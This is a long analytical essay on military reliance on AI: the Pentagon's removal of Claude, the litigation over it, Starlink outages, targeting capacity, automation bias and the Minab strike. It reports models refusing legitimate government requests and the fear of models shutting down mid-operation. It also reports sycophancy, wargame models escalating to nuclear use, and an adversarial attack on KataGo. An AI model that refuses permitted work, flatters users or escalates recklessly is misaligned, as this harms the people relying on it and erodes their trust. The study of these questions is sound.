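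The Pentagon's move away from Claude went faster than the most pessimistic forecast but missed its deadline. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, a story that Prensa Libre carried in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the same report, says the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of so many systems. The move took about seven months. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, though having several would not help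 a headquarters that had lost its network.

The district court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, a month after the order to remove the company's products.

### Who could have switched it off?

Michael justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, the kind of sudden loss that planners fear most. But the company submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users typed. A deployed copy of Claude Gov also stays the same until someone replaces it with a new model. The Pentagon ended the service itself, but if Anthropic had walked away in the middle of the war, the copy inside Maven would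 have kept working and slowly fallen behind newer models.

This protection comes from how the Pentagon installed the model. An officer who uses a commercial chatbot running on the supplier's computers could lose access at any moment. A model can also be partly unavailable because it refuses certain requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this. The refusals were a nuisance for an office, but a targeting cell that got one during an attack would have to do the task itself immediately.

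Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views and that the designation was arbitrary. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted an appeal. The federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, citing the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining operations.

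The two courts may have had different dangers in mind. Lin mainly considered whether the company could reach in and switch off its product, and the evidence before her ruled that out. The appeals court's phrase also covers a model that stops on its own because of limits its makers trained into it. Careful testing before deployment could uncover many such refusals, though probably not the ones that only an unforeseen situation would trigger.

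On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November, expected the court to agree. A win would not by itself restore the Pentagon's use of Claude, because Lin's ruling accepts that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier.

This was a planned withdrawal of one language model, with months of notice and other suppliers available. Maven's maps, image recognition and data feeds stayed in place, and most of the staff had learned their jobs before Claude existed. Suddenly losing the whole system in combat would be much more disruptive, and we can't tell from the Claude case how a headquarters would cope.

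### Losing Starlink in combat

No headquarters is publicly known to have lost its AI tools during a battle. The closest comparison is the war in Ukraine, where both armies came to rely on Starlink to carry drone video, messages and orders. SpaceX, the American company that runs Starlink, supplied Ukraine openly, while Russian units used terminals obtained through middlemen.

On the night of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed the internal software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that the service was down along the entire front. He said Ukrainian crews kept fighting without sending live video to their headquarters, and used attack drones for reconnaissance. One drone commander told Reuters that his unit had to postpone several missions. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system gathers video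 from thousands of drone crews, saw a huge risk in depending on cloud services to command troops.

The outage does not appear to have changed the front line. It was short, and the Russians had no warning of it either, so they could not have prepared an attack to exploit it. Their own terminals also stopped working. But an enemy who jammed a headquarters would know about the disruption in advance and still have working equipment.

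Something similar happened to Russian forces in early February 2026, when Ukraine and SpaceX restricted Starlink to terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities. Ukraine had announced the plan, so the Russians had at most a few days' notice, too little time to build a replacement. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. He was not a neutral witness, but Russian military bloggers also complained of serious problems.

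Ukrainian troops then retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, according to an AFP analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. It was their fastest gain since the summer of 2023. The institute thought the Ukrainians were probably taking advantage of the block. The loss of Starlink was not the only possible reason for the gain. The Russian government was also slowing down Telegram, a messaging app many of its soldiers used at the front, and Ukrainian commanders may have been planning the attacks anyway. Russian units improvised with radios, cables and long-range Wi-Fi links. Some Ukrainian units lost service too, because they had not registered their terminals in time.

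A supplier's decision can disrupt a military operation without notice. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022. Drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav stalled, though Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX disputed the report.

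These cases are about communications, so they are only a limited guide to losing AI. Starlink moves information but does not interpret it. A Russian major who lost it in February 2026 still knew how to plan an attack but had trouble communicating the plan. A major who had always relied on AI might be unable to make a good plan, even with a working radio. An AI outage would be milder in one way, because the staff could still talk to one another and call for help. But it could also be worse, because soldiers who lose their internet can go back to radio, which armies still teach, while planners who lose their software may have no other method they know well.

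The comparison is closest where the AI runs in a distant data centre. If a headquarters reaches its software over a satellite link, losing the link would mean losing the software too. Its officers would have less help working out what was happening just as they stopped receiving information.

### Why 20 experts can't do the work of 2,000

Even a staff with no loss of skill might be overwhelmed in an outage because it could be too small to do the work without the tool. Probasco's August 2024 case study compares the 18th Airborne Corps' 20-person targeting cell with a 2,000-person cell from 2003. The Pentagon did not start using Claude Gov until March 2025, so the hundredfold reduction in staff reflects mostly image recognition, data fusion and better-organised work, and taking away a language model would not undo it.

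Suppose both cells could handle 1,000 targets a day. The figure is invented, though US forces did strike that many on the first day against Iran. The 2,000 people working without Maven would each account for half a target a day. If the modern cell lost Maven, its 20 people could handle about 10 targets a day, even if they were as good at the manual work as the staff of 2003. That is 1 percent of the original 1,000, which leaves a capacity gap of 990 targets a day.

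If the 20 had also fallen out of practice and worked at half their old speed, they would manage only five targets. The skill gap is the five targets lost, so even the best retraining would recover only those five and leave the other 990 undone.

| Staff | Maven | Skill at manual work | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | Working | Any | 1,000 |
| 20 people | Down | Full | 10 |
| 20 people | Down | Half | 5 |
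| 2,000 people | Down | Full | 1,000 |
| 2,000 people | Down | Half | 500 |

The bottom row shows that skill still matters, because its effect is multiplied by the number of people in the force. Losing half its skill reduces the output of a 20-person cell by five targets a day, and that of a 2,000-person cell by 500. An army that rushed in 1,980 reinforcements during a long outage would therefore depend heavily on their training, but it would be too late to give them much.

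The 1 percent figure is only a rough guide. It is based on equal output per person in small and large teams, but small teams usually spend less time coordinating. Some improvements since 2003, such as better digital maps and faster computers, might also remain available during an outage, and the staff would then do better than their predecessors.

Other estimates give a smaller gap. With the tenfold gain that CSIS reported for the first day of strikes on Iran, a force that handles 1,000 targets a day would drop to about 100 without the tool, instead of 10. The anonymous official's estimates, a tenfold gain from image recognition and a fivefold gain from language models, imply a drop to about 20. If the force lost only its language model, the same estimates imply a drop to 200. No one measured these figures by switching the system off, and the actual loss would differ between headquarters.

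Some descriptions of Maven use a different unit of time. Defense News' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* (2024) reports that a small team using it may be able to examine 1,000 targets per hour, based on the corps' experiments. Most of these candidates never become strikes. The ratio of targets examined with and without the system would still be 100 to 1, so 20 people without it might examine ten an hour.

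Planning seems to involve a smaller capacity gap than targeting. In the staff college trial that Small Wars Journal described, students without AI spent a combined 70 hours or so on their mission analysis. If the two students with AI agents had lost them and worked at their classmates' rate, each would have needed about 35 hours. That is too slow for a fast-moving battle but possible before a deliberate attack, if both students know how to do a mission analysis. A skill gap could therefore decide whether the headquarters produces a sound plan.

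Skill also affects which targets a small cell handles. Hitting ten targets out of 1,000 might achieve far more than 1 percent of the military effect if they are well chosen, such as the bridge carrying the enemy's supplies or the radar guarding an airfield. An experienced officer might find them in an hour, while a less experienced one might start at the top of the last list the software produced. But even the best ten targets would not be enough for a commander who had to destroy 300 missile launchers before they could fire.

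## What happens when the tool works but its answers are wrong?

In a *silent failure*, the tool keeps running but gives wrong answers without warning. Officers would notice an outage, but here symbols still appear on the map and ranked lists still arrive, so nobody sees a reason to switch to a backup.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot missile system wrongly classified friendly aircraft as threats, and its crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) says the crews followed the system's classifications even though they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. The Patriot's software followed fixed rules, as Talbert points out, so this kind of failure is older than modern AI.

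### When an enemy deceives the system

Armies have always tried to fool each other's observers, as the Allies did with dummy tanks before the Normandy landings. An enemy can do the same to an AI system by changing what the system's sensors pick up or by planting false information in the data it uses. The main difference is that a trick that fools one headquarters' AI may fool every headquarters that runs the same model, whereas human analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another.

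The hotel exercise that Talbert described in January 2026 shows that such a failure can look like normal operation. Software used by the red team, the players acting as the enemy, lost track of a man whom an analyst later recognised by his walk. Once he no longer matched the patterns the model had learned, it ranked that camera's feed below more confident matches from other cameras. It was ranking the feeds as it always did, and an analyst watching the top of the list would have seen nothing wrong.

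Without the clue from another sensor, nobody would have thought to rewind the footage, and the analyst's skill would have been useless. Talbert offers the exercise only as an illustration, and one episode can't show how often people outperform software at this task.

Talbert also cites public accounts of large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, where one side used decoy artillery and misleading movements to draw strikes away from its real weapons. The deceived side reportedly lost about half its force. The accounts give few details, and decoys fool people as well as machines, but the accounts suggest that a major military is practising the kind of deception that would cause silent failures.

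### When the situation has changed

A tool can also give wrong answers when nobody is trying to deceive it. A model learns from examples and is most reliable on cases that resemble them. Suppose an enemy tank battalion has run out of fuel and stopped in a line behind a ridge, and its crews have walked away. In every campaign in the software's data, tanks that halted in this way were preparing to defend, so the software predicts a defence and recommends a large attack.

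The software may count the enemy's tanks correctly and still make a wrong prediction about them, perhaps with a high confidence score. To spot the mistake, an officer would need an independent idea of what the enemy ought to be doing. An officer who has planned tank movements knows roughly how much fuel a battalion burns in a day and might wonder when these tanks last got any, while one who has only approved the software's summaries has less reason to ask.

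Fading skills are more dangerous when a tool fails silently than when it stops working. In an outage, a staff with weak skills produces poor plans slowly, and the commander can see that it is struggling. If the tool is giving wrong answers instead, the staff still produces plans quickly and in the usual format, so the commander may not notice that they are bad.

### How many errors get through

The number of errors that get through depends partly on the officers who check the system's recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 20 are wrong. Officers who catch 60 percent of the errors stop 12 and let 8 through. If years of approving lists reduce that rate to 30 percent, they stop 6 and let 14 through. The software is no worse than before, so a report on its accuracy would not reveal the change.

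The time officers have to check each recommendation also depends on how many there are. If ten officers each spend ten hours a day only checking, they have 100 hours between them, which is six minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations or 72 seconds for each of 5,000.

| Recommendations a day | Wrong | Time per check | Missed by officers who catch 60% | Missed by officers who catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
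| 1,000 | 20 | 6 minutes | 8 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 72 seconds | 40 | 70 |

An officer with six minutes could find a recent photograph of a building and compare it with an older one. Doing this in 72 seconds would be hard, so even skilled officers would probably catch fewer than 60 percent, and the bottom row is probably too optimistic. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

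A better tool could make up for weaker officers, but only while its errors stay rare. If the software's error rate fell from 2 percent to 1 percent, officers who catch only 30 percent of errors would let through 7 errors per 1,000 recommendations, fewer than skilled officers let through with the old version. That is a serious argument for improving the software before working on officers' skills. But an enemy's deception could cause many errors at once. If decoys made a fifth of one day's recommendations wrong, the skilled officers would let 80 errors through and the weaker ones 140.

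Checking also produces false alarms. Suppose the officers who catch 12 errors a day also object to 5 percent of the 980 sound recommendations. They would then hold up 61 strikes a day, 49 of them (about four in five) by mistake. Under a commander in a hurry, they might soon learn to stop objecting, even though they could still spot errors as well as before.

### Why people accept answers without checking

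Automation bias has appeared in experiments for decades. In a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, three-quarters of pilots responding to an engine fire followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the wrong engine. A quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments of this kind in which crews with the electronic checklist also talked to each other less before acting, so they lost a chance to catch the mistake.

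People make an *error of commission* when they follow a wrong instruction from the system, and an *error of omission* when they fail to act because it gave no alert. For example, a pilot might miss a slow loss of altitude because no alarm sounded. Omission is probably the bigger danger in a silent failure, because the system also gives no alert when nothing is wrong.

Expertise only partly protects against a tool's errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong advice from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading breast scans, though the least experienced were more likely to follow it. In another study, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. An officer therefore needs both the skill to recognise a mistake and the habit of looking for one, and training that restores the skill could leave the habit unchanged.

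Two American studies from early 2026, summarised in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, found that chatbots can weaken this habit. In the first, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school gave people reasoning puzzles and let them consult a chatbot they had secretly set up to be wrong some of the time. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after mistakes. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate it.

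These figures also show why people surrender their judgment to a chatbot. If the gains from right answers and the losses from wrong ones stayed the same, a chatbot would raise the average score as long as it was right more than about 38 percent of the time. Real tools are right far more often than that, so an officer who accepts every answer will usually do well until an enemy finds a way to make the tool give wrong ones.

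The other study, from Princeton, asked people to find the hidden rule behind sets of numbers. A chatbot on its ordinary settings tended to give them examples that fitted their first guess, which made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule. People who saw unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often. An intelligence officer who suspects an attack from the north and asks a chatbot for supporting evidence might get a persuasive case that doesn't mention the bridges the enemy is building in the east.

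Both experiments tested members of the public on short puzzles with no lives at stake. The West Point cadets who judged aircraft on a screen rarely switched to a wrong answer on a machine's advice. But the cadets had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot first. This may explain part of the difference, and it suggests that whether officers decide before or after seeing an AI's advice matters as much as their attitude to AI.

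Career incentives could make soldiers less willing to object than volunteers in a laboratory. Hay argues that a commander who overrides the software and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows it can say that the Army's best tool recommended the decision. He also says that nobody yet knows how automation bias will appear in Army units under the stress of combat.

Sometimes analysts miss wrong answers because they lack the time to check them. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports, which Kahn and colleagues doubt, that Israeli analysts approved Lavender's suggestions within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, the resulting deaths would be due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. More training would not help those analysts, and their commanders would have to give them more time or fewer targets.

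### Do people handle the unexpected better?

Planners who keep a human in charge usually assume that people will handle unforeseen events better than software. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in human judgment, and Gary Klein, who admired experts, agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice at learning those cues, with prompt and clear feedback.

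Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually don't, although they may feel just as sure of themselves. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right.

Some military work also gives people quick and frequent feedback. An artillery crew sees within a minute or so where its shell landed, and it fires thousands of them. But a general may have to judge whether an enemy is about to attack in the next month only a few times in a career. The enemy is also trying to mislead the general, who may never find out why it acted as it did. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals can have real skill at some of their tasks and misplaced confidence in others. A general's skill at judging terrain is therefore weak evidence that the same general can read an opponent's intentions.

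They also accepted that simple statistical formulas often beat experts where the cues are weak, because a formula weighs them the same way every time. Psychologists have long allowed one exception, from an example by Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. People had an advantage over formulas because they could use such facts. Language models have narrowed this advantage, because a model will probably understand what the broken leg means if, like a person, it receives the report.

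The strongest AI models of 2026 do more than repeat their training data. They solve research problems in mathematics and physics that were new to them, and in some cases new to everyone. But a mathematical problem stays the same while the model works on it, and other people or a computer can check the proof. When a commander asks what an enemy will do next, the enemy adapts, the reports are incomplete and sometimes false, and the commander cannot check the answer before acting on it.

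Opponents can learn to exploit an AI's mistakes, as happened in the board game Go. Computer programs had been much stronger than any human for years when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the best. Their *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports that the attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that could beat any human. The attacking program lost to amateurs, but it had found a situation that KataGo misjudged. A strong amateur then learned the method and used it to beat top programs.

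An army would find it harder to exploit a rival's software in this way, because the attacking program practised many times on a copy of KataGo, and an enemy is unlikely to have a copy of Maven. But Go has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. If a program can be superhuman at Go and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit, a military program that performs well on average could have one too.

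*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and language models played the same roles in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in many individual actions, and they could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a debate among the players, the discussion was shallow and too harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference. Those models are now well behind the best ones, so the results are a weak guide to the tools of late 2026.

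*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, pitted newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned at length about deception and their opponents' beliefs, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly all of the games. One model was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a staff that had tested it only in open-ended games would have misjudged it. The games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have been wiser.

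Wargames like these also have no correct answer, so when experts and models choose different actions, nobody can say who was right. The Air Force's sprints did produce scores, and the software easily beat the typical operator, but the sprints tested problems such as getting a bomber to its target, not judging what an enemy intends. It therefore remains unproven that people handle novelty better in the decisions commanders care about most. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people and software tend to make different mistakes, so an officer who can form a separate view is useful even if that officer is wrong more often than the software.

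### What Israel missed in October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had covered that border with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns. The official inquiries only partly support the many commentators who have blamed the disaster on too much faith in technology.

In February 2025, the Israeli military published summaries of its own inquiries, which concluded that its intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. The officers had obtained plans for a large attack but thought them unrealistic, and signs of unusual activity the night before the attack did not change their minds. A few days later, Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, admitted in its own summary that it had not treated the attack plan as a real threat, and listed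 overreliance on the border barrier among the reasons for the failure.

The technology that the inquiries criticise is therefore the barrier. Hamas attacked its cameras and guns with drones at the start of the assault, so this was a loss of equipment rather than a silent failure. Neither summary blames an AI tool for the misjudgment of Hamas's intentions.

The case is a bigger problem for people who see human judgment as the remedy, because experienced officers with good information failed to foresee something new. Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why. After each of several smaller rounds of fighting between Israel and Hamas, events seemed to confirm that Hamas was deterred. The officers had plenty of feedback, but it came from years in which Hamas was not yet ready to attack. Software trained on data from those years might well have made the same prediction.

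According to press reports, an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned in July 2023 that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the attack plan, but a senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The unit had the skill to recognise the threat but did not act on her warning.

### What went wrong at Minab?

The American strike on the girls' school in Minab is a more likely case of silent failure involving AI, though no published inquiry has established what part the software played. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in war, reports at least 157 deaths, fewer than some earlier counts.

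A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe US forces hit the school, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which carries a Reuters story. The mission concluded that US forces were reckless in failing to update their intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military target. That finding would apply whether people or software had put the building on the target list.

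The Pentagon's inquiry might explain the role of AI, but the Pentagon had not released it by late October. Egypt Independent reports that officials passed it to a general outside Central Command, and that members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. The public account of AI's role therefore comes mainly from leaks, which have changed over time.

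The first accounts of the deadly school strike in Iran blamed people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former officers and others familiar with the campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command had built up over decades. On this account, AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because a closer look at satellite pictures or an internet search would have revealed the school.

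Later reports explained why the evidence never reached the official target database. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, that tool was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. An optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target also exists, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

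In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased inquiry had described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on Palantir's software (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Maven had recommended the site, among others, for the first day. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

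If this is accurate, it is a clear error of omission. Staff took the absence of a flag as a sign that somebody or something had checked, while the supplier thought that checking was the military's job. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". In that case, the failure was not silent. Both accounts could be true if they concern different software or different people, but only the full report is likely to settle it.

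The leaks describe staff who did not look, or did not have time to, and none of these accounts suggests that they had lost the ability to recognise a school. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, which hardly take an expert to recognise. EconoTimes reports that Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had reduced, did not assess the site before the strike. Better training for the remaining officers would not have replaced those specialists.

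Some evidence suggests that skills are fading, but it points to a cause other than AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades in which the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Project Maven began that year, so the software cannot have caused the shortage, though it may have made it easier to tolerate.

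It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Staff working by hand would have used the same out-of-date entry, but they would have handled fewer targets and perhaps looked at each for longer. Some targeting experts want more automation, such as software that compares every target with public maps and flags anything odd for a person to check. Such software might well have caught this error. The analyst in 2019 had already caught it by eye, but the note stayed in a tool that the people choosing targets did not use.

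## When is dependence worth the risk?

A force that avoids AI to escape outages and silent failures gives up whatever the tools would add when they work, and it may have to fight an enemy that uses them. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* reports that a minority of Chinese military writers expect machines to replace people completely, because war will become too fast and complex for humans. If they are right, officers who can plan unaided will be of little use, and a force should spend its money on keeping the machines running.

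### The case for dependence

Armed forces have long let skills go when a machine did the job better. Navies stopped teaching most sailors to handle sails once ships had engines, and few people think this left their fleets unready. When an engine fails, the crew usually repairs it, switches to another or calls a tug. A headquarters could likewise keep copies of its software on local computers, buy spare communication links and pay a second supplier. A spare system restores full performance, while staff who have practised with paper maps can only replace the software slowly.

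Warnings that tools weaken minds also have a poor record. Margondai and colleagues point out that Plato condemned writing for this reason. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is weak evidence about commanders, since healthier people may simply use more technology, and someone can stay mentally sharp and still forget how to plan a river crossing. But it counts against the general claim that relying on machines dulls people's minds.

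The skills a force would lose by depending on AI may not have been very good. In one of the Air Force's sprints, fewer than half the options that operators devised alone were viable, and experienced Israeli officers with good information misread Hamas before October 2023. Keeping people involved can also make results worse. Margondai and colleagues describe a review of 106 experiments, most older than today's language models, in which people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone.

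AI may also improve much faster than officers gain experience. In late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65 percent on a set of hard science questions, while the best AI model scored 39 percent. Within about a year, models were outscoring the specialists. By the time today's lieutenants command brigades, a small model on a laptop might be a better backup than any officer.

The most urgent argument for depending on AI is that it can speed up decisions. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* explains that commands are especially interested in using AI to run campaigns, where commanders must quickly combine a lot of information to make life-and-death decisions. According to the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, the US Army's leaders have told the force to put AI into command posts to speed up decisions and keep the initiative. Suppose two similar brigades meet, and one issues new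 orders every six hours while the other needs a day. The slower brigade might lose before an AI outage happens, even if it could handle one perfectly.

These are good reasons to adopt AI, but weaker reasons to stop practising without it. The slow brigade loses because it has no AI, and it would be just as fast as its opponent if it used the tools and trained its officers to manage without them. To justify dependence, someone would have to show that this training takes more time and money than it is worth. The comparison with sails is also doubtful, because no enemy could stop every engine in a fleet at the start of a battle, but one might be able to disable a shared network. The US Navy brought back the sextant because of a similar worry.

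### AI as a remedy for weak commanders

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) may be the clearest case of a military that hopes AI will make up for its commanders' weaknesses. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and it criticises its own officers in print. The analyst Dennis Blasko has described slogans, such as the "Five Incapables", that stand for longer official criticisms. In recent years, those criticisms have questioned whether "some" leaders can command in combat. The slogans are not test results, and they may be partly meant to push officers to train harder.

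In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products that the PLA sent to companies in 2023 and 2024. They conclude that the PLA especially values decision-support systems because it sees them as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. One request was for software to predict how certain kinds of events would develop, and another was for help planning commanders' responses to major international and domestic events. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they are better evidence of what the PLA wants to try than of what its commanders now depend on.

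Some Chinese officers also see AI as a way to pass the United States. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which runs China's military, calling AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. A military that believes it is behind has less to lose by depending on a new tool, because the old way of fighting favours its opponent.

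The commission's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, takes a different line in public. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) ran a keyword search of its articles from 2018 to mid-2026. The number of articles insisting that a human commander keeps final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of this increase came from the newspaper publishing more about AI in general, since the share of AI-related articles that made this point only rose from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent. Lim found almost no support for the idea that AI could replace commanders.

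Several articles warn about the tools themselves. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that on the last day of 2024 the paper said AI must remain a "tool guided by human judgment". According to DT Next, the paper's article also preferred an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes". Officers who worked that way would keep practising planning, the part of the job most worth protecting, but this arrangement is hard to reconcile with the PLA's requests for planning software. In June 2026 the paper warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* quotes its concern that this could damage "the quality of command decisions".

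These warnings are about AI's faults and who is responsible for decisions, which is not quite the same as warning that officers will forget how to decide. Lim also acknowledges that an official newspaper can't show what officers privately think.

Lim is sceptical that AI can rescue the PLA. President Xi Jinping has purged much of its high command, including, in January 2026, the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. Lim argues that frightened officers will exaggerate their units' readiness, and that any AI fed with their reports will repeat the exaggerations. Tools that rely on sensors, such as those that recognise ships in satellite images, would be much less affected. A unit that invents its exercise results out of fear could also hide fading skills by inventing the results of a test without software.

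Chinese plans also affect how much other countries should fear depending on AI. Kania (2025) writes in *Command Confrontation* that leading PLA theorists expect command and information systems to be the main targets in a war, and want to paralyse the enemy's while keeping their own running. China has prepared for attacks on its own systems with a large underground fibre-optic network and other backups. If the PLA fights as its theorists propose, an opponent's worst outages would come in the first hours, when its commanders have the most decisions to make.

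### How reliability reduces practice

Three mathematical models from 2026 help to show when dependence might pay. All of them are theory, and none uses data on soldiers.

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) consider an employer who must decide how much work to leave to an AI over two periods. The worker's skill *s* is the share of tasks the worker would get right alone. The AI's capability *α* is the share it gets right when it works, and *π* is the probability that it fails. When it fails, the worker does everything. The employer chooses the worker's engagement *h*, which is how much of the work the worker handles even though the AI could do it.

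The workers in this analysis are all worse than the AI, so engaging them lowers output today. The benefit comes later, because engagement changes their skill:

change in skill = (1 − *π*) × [*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*] × (*α* − *s*)

Here *φ* is how fast people learn and *γ* is how fast they forget. If the employer leaves everything to the AI, *h* is zero and the term in square brackets equals −*γ*, so skill falls. Engagement slows the forgetting and adds some learning. The learning depends on *π* because people practise working alone only when the AI fails.

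Skill stays level when the bracket is zero, which happens at *h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*). Singh and colleagues illustrate one of their results with *φ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3. With those values, if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, 57 percent of the work must pass through the worker to keep skill from falling. The share rises to 92 percent if the AI fails 5 percent of the time, and to 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. These figures illustrate Bainbridge's irony, that a more reliable tool makes human skill less necessary but also harder to keep.

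In the version with a single employer, making the future AI more capable doesn't change how much skill is worth preserving, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is off. Making the AI more reliable does reduce the value of that skill. By the same reasoning, a headquarters would have no reason to cut training for outages just because its new software ranks targets more accurately, but it might if the software can survive jamming. Buyers impressed by a demonstration could easily confuse capability with reliability.

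Singh and colleagues also study two employers competing for workers who prefer jobs that build their skills. This competition leads the employers to shift their efforts from the least skilled workers to the most skilled. The single-employer version is closer to an army, which promotes from within, although some majors leave for companies. In that version, the employer focuses on engaging the weakest workers because they have the most to gain. An army might accept this for a team of similar analysts, but it would work poorly for a headquarters that needs one excellent planner.

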